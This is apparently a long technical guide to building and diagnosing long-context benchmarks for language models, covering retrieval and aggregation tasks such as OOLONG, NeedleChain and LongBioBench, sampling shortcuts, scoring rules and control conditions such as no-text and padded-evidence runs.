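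This means a near-perfect score on the ordinary test partly depends on the guarantee that there is something to find. People who search real documents often don't have that guarantee, so the option makes the test more realistic. It also requires the model to decide when to stop looking, which it can get wrong even if it searches well.

A benchmark that lets models answer "none" needs prompts with and without the needle. It should report two error rates, one for answering "none" when the needle exists and one for inventing an answer when it doesn't. If half the prompts have no needle, a model that always answers "none" would score 50%. Prompts without a needle also need their own category, because confirming that something is absent requires checking the whole prompt.

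Kim and colleagues left refusals out of their accuracy figures, along with answers that reasoning models didn't finish within the token limit. That can inflate the score of a model that often fails to answer, so a designer should at least report how many responses were left out.

### Many matches or a logical condition

Some questions read like simple lookups but take many steps. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-context Language Models Fail in Basic Retrieval Tasks Without Sufficient Reasoning Steps*, tested two kinds on lists of random keys, each with a number as its value. In *multi-matching* retrieval, the model returns every key with a given value. In *logic-based* retrieval, it returns the one key whose value lies within a given range. These are GPT-4o's results when it answered directly:

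| GPT-4o accuracy (%) | 10 items | 100 items | 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| One key has the value | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| Five keys have the value | 100 | 98 | 45 |
| Ten keys have the value | – | 85 | 5 |
| Twenty keys have the value | – | 50 | 0 |
| One key's value is in the range | 87 | 38 | 5 |

Scores decline with more matches partly because an answer counts as correct only if it includes every match. If errors are independent, a model that gets each of 20 matches right 96.6% of the time will get all 20 right only about half the time.

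It doesn't explain everything, though. Yu and colleagues also used lists of 100 invented student résumés and asked for everyone who had attended a certain university. When there were five matches, GPT-4o answered 65% of the questions correctly. Finding ten should be about as hard as finding five twice, which would give 42%, but GPT-4o got none of the ten-match questions right. Measurements inside a model suggest why. The model seemed to retrieve the matches one at a time, and each was harder to retrieve than the last.

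A range condition is difficult for another reason. If someone asks which customer spent between £40 and £45, the matching message might say £43.20. Nothing in the question matches that string, so the model has to compare every amount with the range. Yu and colleagues found that GPT-4o could do this once it wrote the comparisons out:

| GPT-4o accuracy (%), 100 items | Range, keys | Range, résumés | 20 matches, keys | 10 matches, résumés | Output tokens |
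|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 38 | 30 | 50 | 0 | 12 |
| Think step by step, without checking each item | 47 | 37 | 52 | 10 | 340 |
| Check every item | 100 | 100 | 90 | 20 | 1,500 |
| Check every item and keep a running list of matches | 100 | 100 | 92 | 90 | 1,700 |

For *N* items and *n* matches, the last method takes

$$N+\frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

steps. The first term is one check per item. The second comes from rewriting the list each time it grows, which means writing one entry, then two, and so on up to *n*. With 100 résumés and ten matches that is 155 steps. Yu and colleagues say that a model needs at least this many, but their results show only that this many was enough. On the key lists, checking every item without a running list worked almost as well.

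The experiments show why a short question can take many steps to answer. A limit on output tokens can therefore turn a search test into a test of answering without writing out those steps. Yu and colleagues call tasks like these *context-difficult*, because the number of steps depends on the number of items in the prompt. In *question-difficult* tasks, such as following a fixed chain of facts, the number of steps depends on the question.

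A designer should record the amount of evidence and the amount of checking separately when classifying these items. A range question with one match, or with five matches at every length, is a retrieval task by definition, but the checking grows with the prompt, so its results should be reported in a separate row from simple lookups. If the number of matches grows with the prompt, for example because a tenth of the students always attended the university, the evidence grows too, and the question is better classed as an integration task.

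### Building a similar-example test from labelled data

A designer can also build a retrieval test from demonstrations, by making an SSL task with only a few demonstrations of each label. BANKING77, with its 77 labels, is a suitable source. The steps parallel those for a needle test:

1. Pick three demonstrations of each label, 231 in all. They take up about 5,500 tokens.
2. Replace the label names with arbitrary codes, and list all 77 codes in the instructions.
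3. Choose test queries that a person can label from the three matching demonstrations and a few from neighbouring labels.
4. Lengthen the prompt with bank queries that have no code.
5. Run the test queries without any demonstrations. Accuracy should be about 1 in 77, or 1.3%.

Using many labels makes a correct guess unlikely. When each label has few demonstrations, the score depends more on whether the model finds them. An ordinary 64,000-token prompt contains about 35 demonstrations of each label, so a model can overlook most of them and still find one. Giving every label the same number of demonstrations also prevents a model from gaining by choosing the most common label.

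The codes are necessary because, with the original names, a model can match a query about a missing card to the label "card arrival" without reading any demonstrations. If accuracy in the fifth step is well above 1.3%, something in the codes or instructions still reveals the label.

Lengthening the prompt with more labelled queries would add matching demonstrations, so the evidence would grow too. Adding queries without codes keeps the evidence at three demonstrations, but a model may learn to skip them. The designer could instead add coded demonstrations from a different dataset, such as CLINC150. These look the same as the real ones, but CLINC150 also contains banking requests, which the designer has to remove first.

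### One item worked through

Suppose the test query is "It's been two weeks and there's no sign of my new card." The correct label is the one for cards that haven't arrived, which has the code K52 in this prompt. These invented queries are some of those in the prompt:

| Query in the prompt | Code | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| I ordered a card and it still isn't here. | K52 | Evidence |
| Why is my card taking so long to reach me? | K52 | Evidence |
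| My card should have come by now. | K52 | Evidence |
| How many days before a new card gets here? | K08 | Near miss about delivery times |
| The transfer I made hasn't shown up. | K31 | Near miss about a late payment |
| Can I choose the colour of my card? | None | Filler |

The K08 query is a useful near miss because it shares the words "new card" with the test query but has a different meaning. A keyword search would probably rank it above the evidence.

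The designer first runs a short prompt with only the five coded queries above. If strong models or human readers don't choose K52, the item is ambiguous and should be discarded. The designer then runs the full set of 231 demonstrations, followed by the longer prompts with filler. Between runs, the designer should move the three K52 queries to different depths. The queries should also be kept apart, because Bertsch and colleagues found that grouping demonstrations by label can lower accuracy.

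Next, the designer swaps the codes K52 and K08 throughout the prompt, so the correct answer is now K08. A model will change its answer if it uses the demonstrations, but not if it is biased toward one code for some other reason.

Deleting the three K52 demonstrations would be an even simpler check, but a model could still choose K52 by elimination, because the instructions list 77 codes and the prompt would still show examples of the other 76. Also deleting the demonstrations of nine other codes leaves ten without examples and reduces the chance of a correct guess by elimination to one in ten.

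## Building tests that need the whole prompt

In an integration test, every item the designer adds to lengthen the prompt must have some chance of changing the answer, and a program must still be able to check that answer. OOLONG, the benchmark by Bertsch and Pratapa, meets both conditions by asking for statistics about a large collection of texts. Its OOLONG-synth half is artificial, and its OOLONG-real half uses real conversations.

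### Short texts with hidden labels

OOLONG-synth starts from ten datasets of labeled texts, each with two to ten possible labels. The texts include phone messages (spam or not), app reviews (positive or negative) and news stories (four topics). Two datasets are for development and eight for the test. Each prompt contains texts from one dataset, with a date and a user number for each text but no label, so the model has to work out the labels before it can count them.

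Bertsch and Pratapa build a prompt in four steps:

1. Remove bad labels. GPT-4.1 nano and Llama 4 Maverick label every text, and the texts that both get wrong are out. This removes at most 0.635% of a dataset. One such text was an app review that consisted of the words "Kill Me" and had the label "positive".
2. Draw a random share for each label. If the real collection is mostly ordinary messages, a model that knows this could otherwise guess that spam is rarer.
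3. Pick texts to match those shares until the prompt reaches about 95% of the target length, and give them random users and dates.
4. Ask 25 questions about the same prompt.

The first step matters more in OOLONG-synth than in an ordinary classification test, where a wrong label spoils only one question, because here it can spoil every question that counts the mislabelled text.

Each dataset has two prompts at each length, so 400 test questions share only 16 prompts. Sharing prompts saves money, but if a model miscounts one, it may get several answers wrong at once. Confidence intervals should therefore be computed by resampling prompts rather than individual questions.

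| Type | Example | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | How many messages are spam? | Label every message and count |
| User | Which of these five users sent the most spam? | Find their messages, label them and count |
| Timeline | In which month did spam first outnumber other messages? | Label messages, group them by month and compare |

Some of these questions don't need the whole prompt. A comparison of two users depends only on their messages, and finding the most common date requires no labels. Bertsch and Pratapa acknowledge that the relevant part ranges from a handful of items to every line. A designer who wants a pure integration score should report the narrow questions separately.

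### Partial credit and guessing

Labels, dates and user numbers have to be exactly right. For a number, the score is

$$\text{score}=0.75^{|y-\hat y|}$$

where *y* is the correct answer and *ŷ* is the model's. An answer that is off by one earns 75%, off by five 24% and off by ten 6%.

The tolerance is the same whether the correct count is 20 or 2,000, which makes long prompts harder even for a model that reads them equally well. Suppose a model labels 99% of messages correctly and counts perfectly, and 60% of the messages are spam. Its expected score for the number of spam messages is about 84% with 100 messages but only about 50% with 1,000, because there are more labelling errors. (This probably isn't the main reason for OOLONG's falling scores, since supplying the correct labels raised them only slightly.)

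The benchmark also has a random baseline, which picks at random from the valid labels, users or dates and answers a counting question with the number of texts divided by the number of labels. On the new set of OOLONG-synth questions in *Trained Agentic Context Management* (Sandlund, 2026), the baseline scored 22.6% at 10,000 tokens and 16.1% at 320,000. A score of 48% is therefore less impressive than it would be if guessing scored zero.

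### Scores by length

| OOLONG-synth score (%) | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 87.6 | 81.9 | 70.6 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 84.5 | 76.1 | 61.2 | 46.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 62.8 | 55.7 | 50.0 | 48.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 79.3 | 69.8 | 64.3 | 53.5 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 54.0 | 47.3 | 35.3 | 23.1 |

Part of the decline comes from models running out of output tokens or refusing to answer. Refusals are why GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-5.

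Newer models have the same problem. In Sandlund's test, GPT-5.4 scored 71.8% at 10,000 tokens and 47.9% at 320,000, with 30 questions per length. It scored 95.4% on RULER at both lengths. *LongHarness Bench* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol on 50 OOLONG-synth questions at 128,000 tokens. The standard error is about seven points, so this isn't clearly better than Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.6 Sol got 91.5% on eight-needle MRCR with prompts at least twice as long, so a good search score is weak evidence that a model can count. Neither paper tested GPT-6 Astra.

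### What a model can learn from 51 messages

As with the most common complaint, a small sample can be enough to identify the most common label. Suppose 600 of 1,000 messages are spam and a model reads only 51 of them, chosen at random. The number of spam messages among the 51 averages 30.6, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{51\times0.6\times0.4\times\frac{1000-51}{1000-1}}\approx3.4$$

The model names the right label if at least 26 of the 51 messages it reads are spam, which happens about 93% of the time. If the full set is in random order, these can be the first 51.

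The same sample is nearly useless for an exact count. An estimate scaled up from it to 1,000 messages has a standard error of about 67 and would score less than 5% on average under OOLONG's scoring rule.

How well the shortcut works depends on the margin between the labels:

| Split of 1,000 messages | Chance of naming the commoner label after reading 51 | Messages to read for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
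| 600 to 400 | 93% | About 60 |
| 550 to 450 | 77% | About 210 |
| 520 to 480 | 62% | About 630 |
| 510 to 490 | 56% | About 870 |

Choosing the label shares at random doesn't solve this, because most random splits are lopsided. If the designer draws the share of spam uniformly between 0% and 100%, a model that reads 51 messages identifies the more common label about 95% of the time.

A narrow margin solves this problem but makes the result sensitive to labeling errors. With a 510-to-490 split, a model that reads every message but labels only 95% of them correctly will name the wrong label about one time in ten.

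### Which questions force full reading

The type of question matters as much as the margin. This table shows the expected score of a model that reads a random half of 1,000 messages without any mistakes and makes its best estimate from them:

| Question | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Which label is more common? (600 to 400) | Practically 100% |
| Which label is more common? (510 to 490) | 74% |
| What percentage is spam, to the nearest whole number? (OOLONG's partial credit) | 73% |
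| Which customer spent the most? | 50% |
| How many messages are spam? (OOLONG's partial credit) | 18% |
| Are the two labels equally common? (500 to 500, answered "yes" only if the sample is tied) | 5% |
| List every customer who reported a fire | 0% for exact match, 67% for F1 |

Questions that ask for exact counts, exact ties or complete lists with exact-match scoring come closest to forcing a model to read everything. A question about the most common label does so only when the top two labels have close counts. Asking for a percentage is a weaker test, because an error of ten messages in 1,000 changes the answer by only one percentage point.

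Finding the biggest spender is a special case. The model has to check every message, since any of them could contain the highest amount, but it needs to remember only the highest amount so far and that customer's name. The task tests thorough reading with very little integration.

A designer can calculate such figures for any benchmark without running a model, because the correct label of every item is known. A program hides a random 95%, 90% or 50% of the items, answers each question using the correct labels of the rest, and scores the answers. If a model scores no higher than the program does with 10% of the items, its score is no evidence that it used more than 10% of the prompt. OOLONG's random baseline covers only the case in which a model reads nothing.

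### Game transcripts with statistics by fans

The texts in OOLONG-synth are independent, so a developer could label them one at a time and have a program add up the results. OOLONG-real is harder to split up. It consists of transcripts from *Critical Role*, a show in which a group plays Dungeons & Dragons for four or five hours per episode. A fan project, CritRoleStats, recorded by hand the players' dice rolls and the spells their characters cast in each episode, and Bertsch and Pratapa use those records as the answer key. A prompt contains 1 to 24 episodes, or 55,000 to 1.3 million tokens.

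Counting the rolls in an episode requires understanding the conversation. In one passage, the players mention many numbers but make only seven rolls. In another, a player takes back a roll because of a mistake about the rules and rolls again, and the two attempts count as one roll. A program that searched for numbers would miscount the rolls in both passages.

Other questions need much less text. Answering "What is the first spell cast in this episode?" requires only the transcript up to that spell, and finding the second spell in a particular episode is retrieval with a little counting. Scores on these questions shouldn't be averaged with scores on questions about the total number of rolls.

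Because the statistics are public, models might have memorized them. To check, Bertsch and Pratapa asked three models 100 of the benchmark's questions, three times each, giving them the campaign and episode numbers but not the transcript. On average, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 3.3 right, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 1.7 and GPT-5.2 got 0.3. The correct answers were either numbers that the models didn't repeat on another try or, for questions about the most common kind of roll, guesses of a kind that is common in the game generally. The real prompts don't give episode numbers, which would make memorized statistics even harder to use.

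This check provides good evidence against memorization, but it counts only exactly correct answers. The benchmark gives partial credit for near misses, so a designer who copies the check should also score the answers by the benchmark's rule. That would show how many points a model can get from general knowledge of the game.

Gemini 3 Pro scored 64.7% with one episode and 54.1% with three, while GPT-5 fell from 58.7% to 36.5%. Some of the lost points may come from errors in the fans' records. If the fans' total is off by one, a model that gives the true total gets only 75%. Several people checked the records, but they are harder to filter than short labelled texts.

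### Listing pairs instead of counting them

Zhang and colleagues built a harder test, OOLONG-Pairs, from one of OOLONG-synth's datasets. Each text in the dataset is a question, such as "What is the highest waterfall in the United States?", labeled by the kind of answer it calls for. The test has 20 queries, each with prompts of 1,024 to about 1 million tokens. The first query is to list all pairs of users who have each asked at least one question about a number or a location.

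If the query asked only for the number of pairs, a model could calculate it from totals, as with the customers who live in the same city. With 60 qualifying users, there are 60 × 59 / 2 = 1,770 pairs. The formula is longer when the two users have to meet different conditions. If *a* users meet the first condition, *b* the second and *c* both, the number of pairs is

$$ab-\frac{c(c+1)}{2}$$

With *a* = 30, *b* = 20 and *c* = 5, that is 585 pairs.

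Listing the pairs blocks this shortcut because the answer has 1,770 lines. At about ten tokens per line, the model has to write nearly 18,000 tokens, and doubling the number of qualifying users would roughly quadruple the output.

However, only the output grows quadratically. All 20 queries depend on facts about individual users, such as the labels and dates of their questions, so a model can judge the users one by one and then combine the names mechanically. It doesn't have to compare one user's text with another's, as it would if the task were to find messages that contradict each other.

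The long output also makes a low score hard to interpret. GPT-5 scored 0.1% on OOLONG-Pairs with 32,000 tokens, compared with 44.0% on ordinary OOLONG questions about the same dataset with 131,000. The model may have mislabelled the users' questions or failed to write out the list. Calculating F1 over pairs also exaggerates omissions. A model that finds half of the qualifying users can list only about a quarter of the pairs, so its F1 score is at most 40%, whereas a list of those users would score 67%.

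Pham and colleagues avoid the long list. One of their tasks contains 200 Python programs, and the model has to find the pairs that always produce the same output. Only five of the 19,900 possible pairs are correct, and other programs differ only slightly in behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol found exactly those five in 44% of the prompts when it read the programs directly. A model can avoid comparing every pair by first grouping the programs by purpose, but it still has to compare the two programs in a pair to tell whether they match. The answer key is less certain than OOLONG's, because two programs count as equivalent if both pass the tests for the same problem, but they might differ on an input that the tests don't cover.

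### Counting words in RULER

*RULER* (2024) contains two much simpler aggregation tasks, and *Learning how to Forget* (2026) gives their settings. In the common-word task, the model has to name the ten words that occur 30 times each in a long list where every other word occurs three times. In the frequent-word task, the text consists of made-up words, and the frequency of the *k*th most common word is proportional to 1/*k*². Dots replace the most common word, and the model has to name the next three most common.

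These tasks are easy to score and to generate at any length, but they are artificial. Few people need a language model to count random words, which an ordinary program does perfectly.

The common-word and frequent-word tasks don't require reading the whole prompt, either. A random third of the common-word list contains about ten occurrences of each common word and at most three of any other word, which is enough to identify all ten common words about 97% of the time. The frequent-word task is an even weaker test of full reading, because each word's share of the text stays the same as the prompt gets longer. About 1,000 words are usually enough to tell the fourth most common word from the fifth, whether the prompt has 10,000 tokens or a million.

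Sandlund's results show how different the two tasks are. Sandlund fine-tuned a small model to divide long texts among copies of itself and combine their results. The model scored 93% on the frequent-word task at both 10,000 and 320,000 tokens, but its score on the common-word task fell from 100% to 18%. According to Sandlund, the model discarded information when it combined the results, and this did more damage as the other words diluted the common ones. Each task had only five questions at each length, but a drop that large is unlikely to be chance.

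RULER's average score showed little of this because eight of its 13 tasks are needle tests, on which the model always scored 100%. The average at 320,000 tokens was therefore still 85.8%.

Kim and colleagues made the common-word task harder by having the common words occur 20 times and the others ten. In a random half of the list, a common word occurs about ten times and some of the many other words occur almost as often by chance, which makes sampling much less reliable. But they report that this version is also difficult in short prompts, so a low score on a long prompt is weaker evidence that length is the problem.

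### Questions from a database

Another way to get exact answers is to run a query on a database and use the result as the correct answer. HoloBench, from *Holistic Reasoning with Long-Context LMs*, does this with existing databases and turns each row of a table into text for the prompt. The designer can choose how many relevant and irrelevant rows to include and where to put them.

This control makes it possible to compare causes of difficulty. Query complexity affected performance most, followed by the amount of relevant information and then prompt length. Finding a maximum or minimum was easier than other queries and suffered less from length, perhaps because the model has to remember only one value. Queries that combined many pieces of information got noticeably harder as prompts grew. *Holistic Reasoning with Long-Context LMs* also reports that grouping the relevant rows generally helped,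 although the best position varied by model. The drawback is that the text consists of table rows written as sentences, so it lacks the digressions and ambiguities of real documents.

Li, Gurung and colleagues (2025) built the prompts in *SciTrek* from 662 real scientific articles, with each prompt 64,000 to 1 million tokens long. A database holds each article's title, authors, number of references and citations of other articles in the collection. To write a question, they ran a query on the database and had a language model translate the query into English, such as "What is the highest number of authors that any single article has?" The model then translated the English back into a query. They kept the question only if both queries gave the same result, and 82.9% of the queries passed this check within ten attempts.

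The test set has 2,121 questions. Three people answered each of 120 questions from the database tables, and at least two of them matched the database's answer for 83.3% of the questions. Three of the 19 most complex questions were ambiguous, so translating back and forth doesn't catch every problem.

The best model, o4-mini, answered 46.5% of the questions correctly with 128,000 tokens of articles. It answered 87.8% correctly when it got the database tables instead, so its main difficulty was finding the information in the articles. GPT-4.1, which had to answer without reasoning first, got 11.7% from the articles and only 53.8% from the tables, so it also had trouble with the calculations.

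The tables average only about 2,000 tokens, so most of the article text is a distractor. A 128,000-token prompt contains about six articles, and the question about the highest number of authors depends on six author lists. The evidence grows with the number of articles, as it should in an integration test, but it remains a small share of the prompt. SciTrek is a good test of finding and combining scattered facts, but it shouldn't count as evidence that a model can use most of a long text.

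### Chains in which every sentence counts

*NeedleChain* (Moon and Lim, 2025) removes the distractors. Each prompt consists of 5 to 200 sentences about people's salaries. One sentence gives an amount, such as "A received $320 last week". Each of the others links two people by giving one's salary as twice, half or the same as the other's. The question is what the last person in the chain earned.

The sentences can be in the order of the calculation (forward), the reverse order (backward) or a random order (mixed). For comparison, a retrieval version gives every person an independent salary and asks about one of them. Each version has 200 test questions at each length. These are the results for Qwen3-32B:

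| Accuracy (%) | 10 sentences | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 100 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| Forward chain | 99.5 | 94.0 | 80.5 | 68.5 | 47.5 |
| Mixed chain | 98.0 | 86.0 | 46.5 | 10.5 | 4.5 |
| Backward chain | 91.5 | 65.0 | 13.5 | 10.5 | 1.5 |

Two hundred sentences are only about 2,000 tokens, so this model failed long before its context window was full. A current model could do much better than this older one, but the contrast with retrieval is striking because the sentences are so similar.

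A model can solve Moon and Lim's example without following the chain in order. B earns twice as much as A, C half as much as B, and D twice as much as C. The model can simply count two doublings and one halving to find that D earns twice A's $320. If it misses a sentence about equal salaries, its answer stays the same. A designer can block the counting shortcut by reversing the wording of some links, for example by writing "B earns twice as much as C" for the second one.

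The task also depends heavily on arithmetic. Moon and Lim changed the question in the retrieval version to "What is the total salary of all mentioned individuals?", so the model needs every sentence to answer it. With 20 sentences, every model scored below 10%. But in one experiment, accuracy rose from 5% to 73% when the model could write code, so most of those failures were mistakes in addition rather than reading. Counting avoids some of this difficulty because the numbers are smaller and the model only adds one each time.

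### Why summaries don't solve the problem

Summarizing is the most natural task that needs a whole document, and it requires no artificial text, but summaries are hard to grade. If a summary leaves out a point, a grader often can't tell whether the model missed it or dropped it as unimportant.

Models can also use the sampling shortcut on summarization tasks. If 10% of 1,000 customers mention broken parts, a random sample of 51 messages contains at least one of those complaints 99.5% of the time. A model that read only those 51 could write a convincing summary of the main problems.

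It's easier to ask for a fact that a good summary would contain. In one ZeroSCROLLS task, for example, the model has to say what percentage of a product's reviews are positive. Asking for an exact count would be stricter, because a model can estimate a percentage quite well from half of the reviews.

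## Controls that show why an answer was right or wrong

A model may get the complaint question wrong because it misread the text, miscounted, or ran out of tokens before it could answer, and it may get the question right by guessing. To tell these causes apart, a designer can run the same items under several conditions and compare the scores.

### Four versions of every item

For a retrieval task, four conditions cover most of the possibilities:

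1. No prompt text. The model gets only the question.
2. Evidence only. It gets the question and the passages needed to answer it.
3. Padded evidence. It gets the same passages plus filler, up to the length of the full prompt.
4. Full prompt. The passages are among the real distractors.

The question, the answer format, the output limit and the scoring rule stay the same throughout. Here are made-up scores for four models that all get 60% on the full prompt:

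| Score (%) | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt text | 5 | 5 | 5 | 55 |
| Evidence only | 95 | 65 | 95 | 95 |
| Padded evidence | 90 | 63 | 65 | 90 |
| Full prompt | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Points missed even with evidence only | 5 | 35 | 5 | 5 |
| Points lost to length | 5 | 2 | 30 | 5 |
| Points lost to real distractors | 30 | 3 | 5 | 30 |

Model A does well until real distractors surround the evidence, so its problem is finding the right passage. Model B scores only 65% even when the prompt contains just the evidence, so it would struggle with these questions at any length. Model C can do the task in a short prompt but loses 30 points when harmless filler is added. Model D's score drops by the same amounts as model A's, but it can answer 55% of the questions without the text. The full prompt raises model D's score by only five points over its score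 without the text, compared with 55 points for model A.

Because the items are the same in every condition, the designer should compare results item by item. With 200 items, a drop from 65% to 60% is a net loss of ten correct answers. If ten answers changed from right to wrong and none from wrong to right, the drop is probably real. If 50 changed from right to wrong and 40 from wrong to right, it could easily be chance.

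### Answers that don't come from the prompt

*MGAL* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) ran the no-text condition on four-option questions about United Nations reports. Average accuracy over 12 models was 73% with the report and 31% without it, compared with 25% for guessing alone. If a model guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer, these scores mean that it knows about 8% of the answers without the report and can work out 64% with it.

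The questions that models could answer without the text were about well-known facts, such as the UN's target date of 2030 for malaria. Models also tended to answer 2030 when asked when a guidance initiative started, but the correct year was 2016. Question writers can therefore ask for details that differ from what a well-informed reader would expect.

Another approach is to remove questions that a model can answer from memory. *100-LongBench* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) drops a question if a model's score on it without the text is above a threshold. That model can then answer fewer of the remaining questions from memory, but a newer model may know more of the answers. Filtering separately for each model would give each one a different test, so it's safer to filter once and still report a no-text score for each model.

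Using invented facts mostly prevents models from answering from memory. In *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) built LongBioBench from biographies of fictional people, with questions such as what someone's hobby is. Their criteria for a task were that models should be able to solve it in a short prompt and should fail it without the prompt.

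To check the first criterion, they ran the tasks at 2,000 tokens. Almost all of the models were nearly perfect on every task except a deliberately hard one, finding two people with a given age difference. For the second, they gave two small models only the questions from the simplest task, and both failed. This check covers only two models and one task, but a model can't have memorized a biography that a program has just generated.

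LongBioBench also uses simpler tasks as controls for harder ones. Its reasoning tasks extend a task in which the model retrieves several facts about different people, so the gap between the two scores should show how much difficulty the reasoning adds. Three models scored above 85% on the retrieval-style tasks, but no model scored above 66.5% on reasoning.

Some models did better at calculating the age difference between two people than at retrieving several facts. This would be impossible if the calculation required the same retrieval plus a subtraction. Yang and colleagues attribute the result to these models finding numbers more easily than other facts. The right control for an age-difference question is therefore one that asks for the same two ages.

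### How much the evidence helps

Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, combined several conditions into one ratio:

$$\text{Share recovered}=\frac{S_{\text{full}}-S_{\text{no text}}}{S_{\text{evidence only}}-S_{\text{no text}}}$$

The denominator is how much the evidence helps the model when nothing else is in the prompt. The numerator is how much it still helps in the full prompt. In the made-up table, the share is 61% for model A, 92% for model B, 61% for model C and 12.5% for model D. Models A and C have the same share even though one has trouble with distractors and the other with length, so the ratio can't replace the padded condition.

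Xia's protocol has no padded condition. Its fourth condition gives the model only the three chunks of text that a keyword search ranks highest. Five open-weight models answered synthetic questions and two sets of questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia passages. These are the results for Qwen2.5-14B:

| F1 score (%) | No text | Evidence only | Full prompt | Search results only | Share recovered, full prompt | Share recovered, search results |
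|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic questions | 0.0 | 90.3 | 53.8 | 97.5 | 58% | 98% |
| HotpotQA | 24.1 | 76.7 | 73.3 | 59.0 | 91% | 64% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 18.6 | 77.4 | 54.9 | 37.8 | 61% | 38% |

All five models scored higher with the search results than with the full prompt on the synthetic questions, and lower on the other two sets. On the Wikipedia questions, the keyword search often missed one of the passages needed. A stronger search that returned 16 chunks raised Qwen2.5-14B's HotpotQA score to 66.3%, still below its score with the full prompt.

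In the first row, the model scored higher with the search results than with the evidence alone, so evidence alone isn't always the best case. Chunks from a search also contain neighbouring text, which can help. The share can therefore exceed 100%, and Xia caps it at 100% for the averages.

The ratio is meaningless if evidence doesn't improve the score. Xia calculates it for groups of similar questions and leaves out groups where evidence doesn't help. For the three main models, that removed nine or ten of HotpotQA's 38 groups, all made up of questions that compare two things. In those groups, Qwen2.5-14B scored 69.8% both with the evidence and without any text.

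Small groups also make the ratio unreliable. The 200 synthetic questions were split into 134 groups, so one answer could decide a group's result. Calculating the ratio from the overall averages avoids this and keeps every question. For the three rows above, that gives 60%, 94% and 62%, close to Xia's figures.

### Checking that the whole prompt arrived

In a further experiment, Xia moved the evidence through synthetic prompts of four lengths. The share recovered by Qwen3-14B fell steeply:

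| Share recovered, full prompt | 4K tokens | 8K | 16K | 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 98% | 62% | 30% | 15% |
| A model that receives only the last 4,900 tokens | 100% | 60% | 30% | 15% |

The second row is a calculation, not a result from the paper, and assumes that the model answers correctly whenever it receives the evidence. The results by evidence position also fit this calculation. In the longest prompts, Qwen3-14B recovered nothing when the evidence was in the first eight tenths of the text, 50% when it was in the ninth tenth and 100% when it was in the last. The last 4,900 tokens of a 32K prompt cover the last tenth and about half of the ninth. Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma3-12B ended up at almost the same share, 16%.

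Xia interprets these results as an effect of length and position. The software's context window was set to 32,768 tokens, so most of the prompts should have fit. But the match is so close that the software may have cut off the beginning of each prompt. If this also happened in the main comparison, the low full-prompt scores on synthetic questions are weak evidence about the models.

A designer can easily check whether the model received the whole prompt. Most software reports how many input tokens it processed, and the designer can compare that number with the length of the prompt. The designer can also put a code word in the first line and ask for it in a few extra runs.

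### A short version for integration tasks

For the complaint question, the evidence is the entire prompt, so the evidence-only condition is the same as the full prompt. The designer instead needs a smaller version of the task, such as the same question about 50 messages. Comparing those 50 messages alone with the same 50 padded with unrelated text to the length of 1,000 shows the effect of length. Comparing the padded version with the full 1,000 messages shows the effect of having more to judge and count. The top complaints should be equally hard to tell apart in the small and full versions.

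The score on short prompts is the model's *baseline ability*. 100-LongBench estimates it as the average score at 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens:

$$\text{Base}=\frac{S_{2\text{k}}+S_{4\text{k}}+S_{6\text{k}}}{3}$$

The effect of length at a longer length *l* is then the relative change from this baseline:

$$\text{LongScore}_l=\frac{S_l-\text{Base}}{\text{Base}}$$

A model that drops from 50% to 40% has a LongScore of −20%. Averaging over lengths from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens changed the ranking of four models considerably:

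| Model | Baseline | Average score on longer prompts | Average LongScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.1 | 40.7 | −31.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.4 | 39.8 | −30.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.0 | 36.3 | −17.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 28.7 | 20.4 | −28.8% |

Qwen2.5-14B has the best average score but loses the largest share of its baseline. Yang and colleagues argue that a plain average mostly reflects a model's general ability. The first two columns support this, since the models rank in the same order in both.

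LongScore has the opposite weakness. Llama-3.2-1B ranks second, although its scores are half those of Qwen2.5-14B. A model that scored 10% at every length would have a LongScore of 0, better than all four models. The formula also doesn't correct for guessing. If a model's score on four-option questions falls from 40% to 25%, its LongScore is −37.5%, even though it now does no better than guessing. A report should therefore give the baseline and the longer scores next to the LongScore, and use the no-text score to correct for guessing.

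Most 100-LongBench tasks use other articles as padding, and longer prompts contain more of them. LongScore therefore combines the effect of length with that of extra distractors, and separating the two requires the padded condition.

### When length alone lowers the score

*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* makes retrieval as easy as possible and varies the filler. The researchers used short problems in math, coding and general knowledge, plus a synthetic task in which the model sums three of 50 listed variables. They put each problem's evidence at the beginning of the prompt and its question at the end. Between the two they put essays, blank spaces, or tokens masked so that the model couldn't use them.

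In separate runs, the model had to recite the evidence and the question, and a recitation counted as correct only if every character matched. With 30,000 tokens of essays in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems perfectly, as many as without the essays. Its accuracy in answering those problems still dropped by 24.2%.

The essays might have distracted the model, but masked tokens can't. The only thing they change is the distance between the evidence and the question:

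| Accuracy (%) without filler and with 30,000 masked tokens | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Adding three variables | 97.0 → 47.0 | 66.0 → 32.0 |
| GSM8K (math) | 86.1 → 66.5 | 64.5 → 49.4 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 62.8 → 41.7 | 53.8 → 42.0 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 57.3 → 7.3 | 34.8 → 26.9 |

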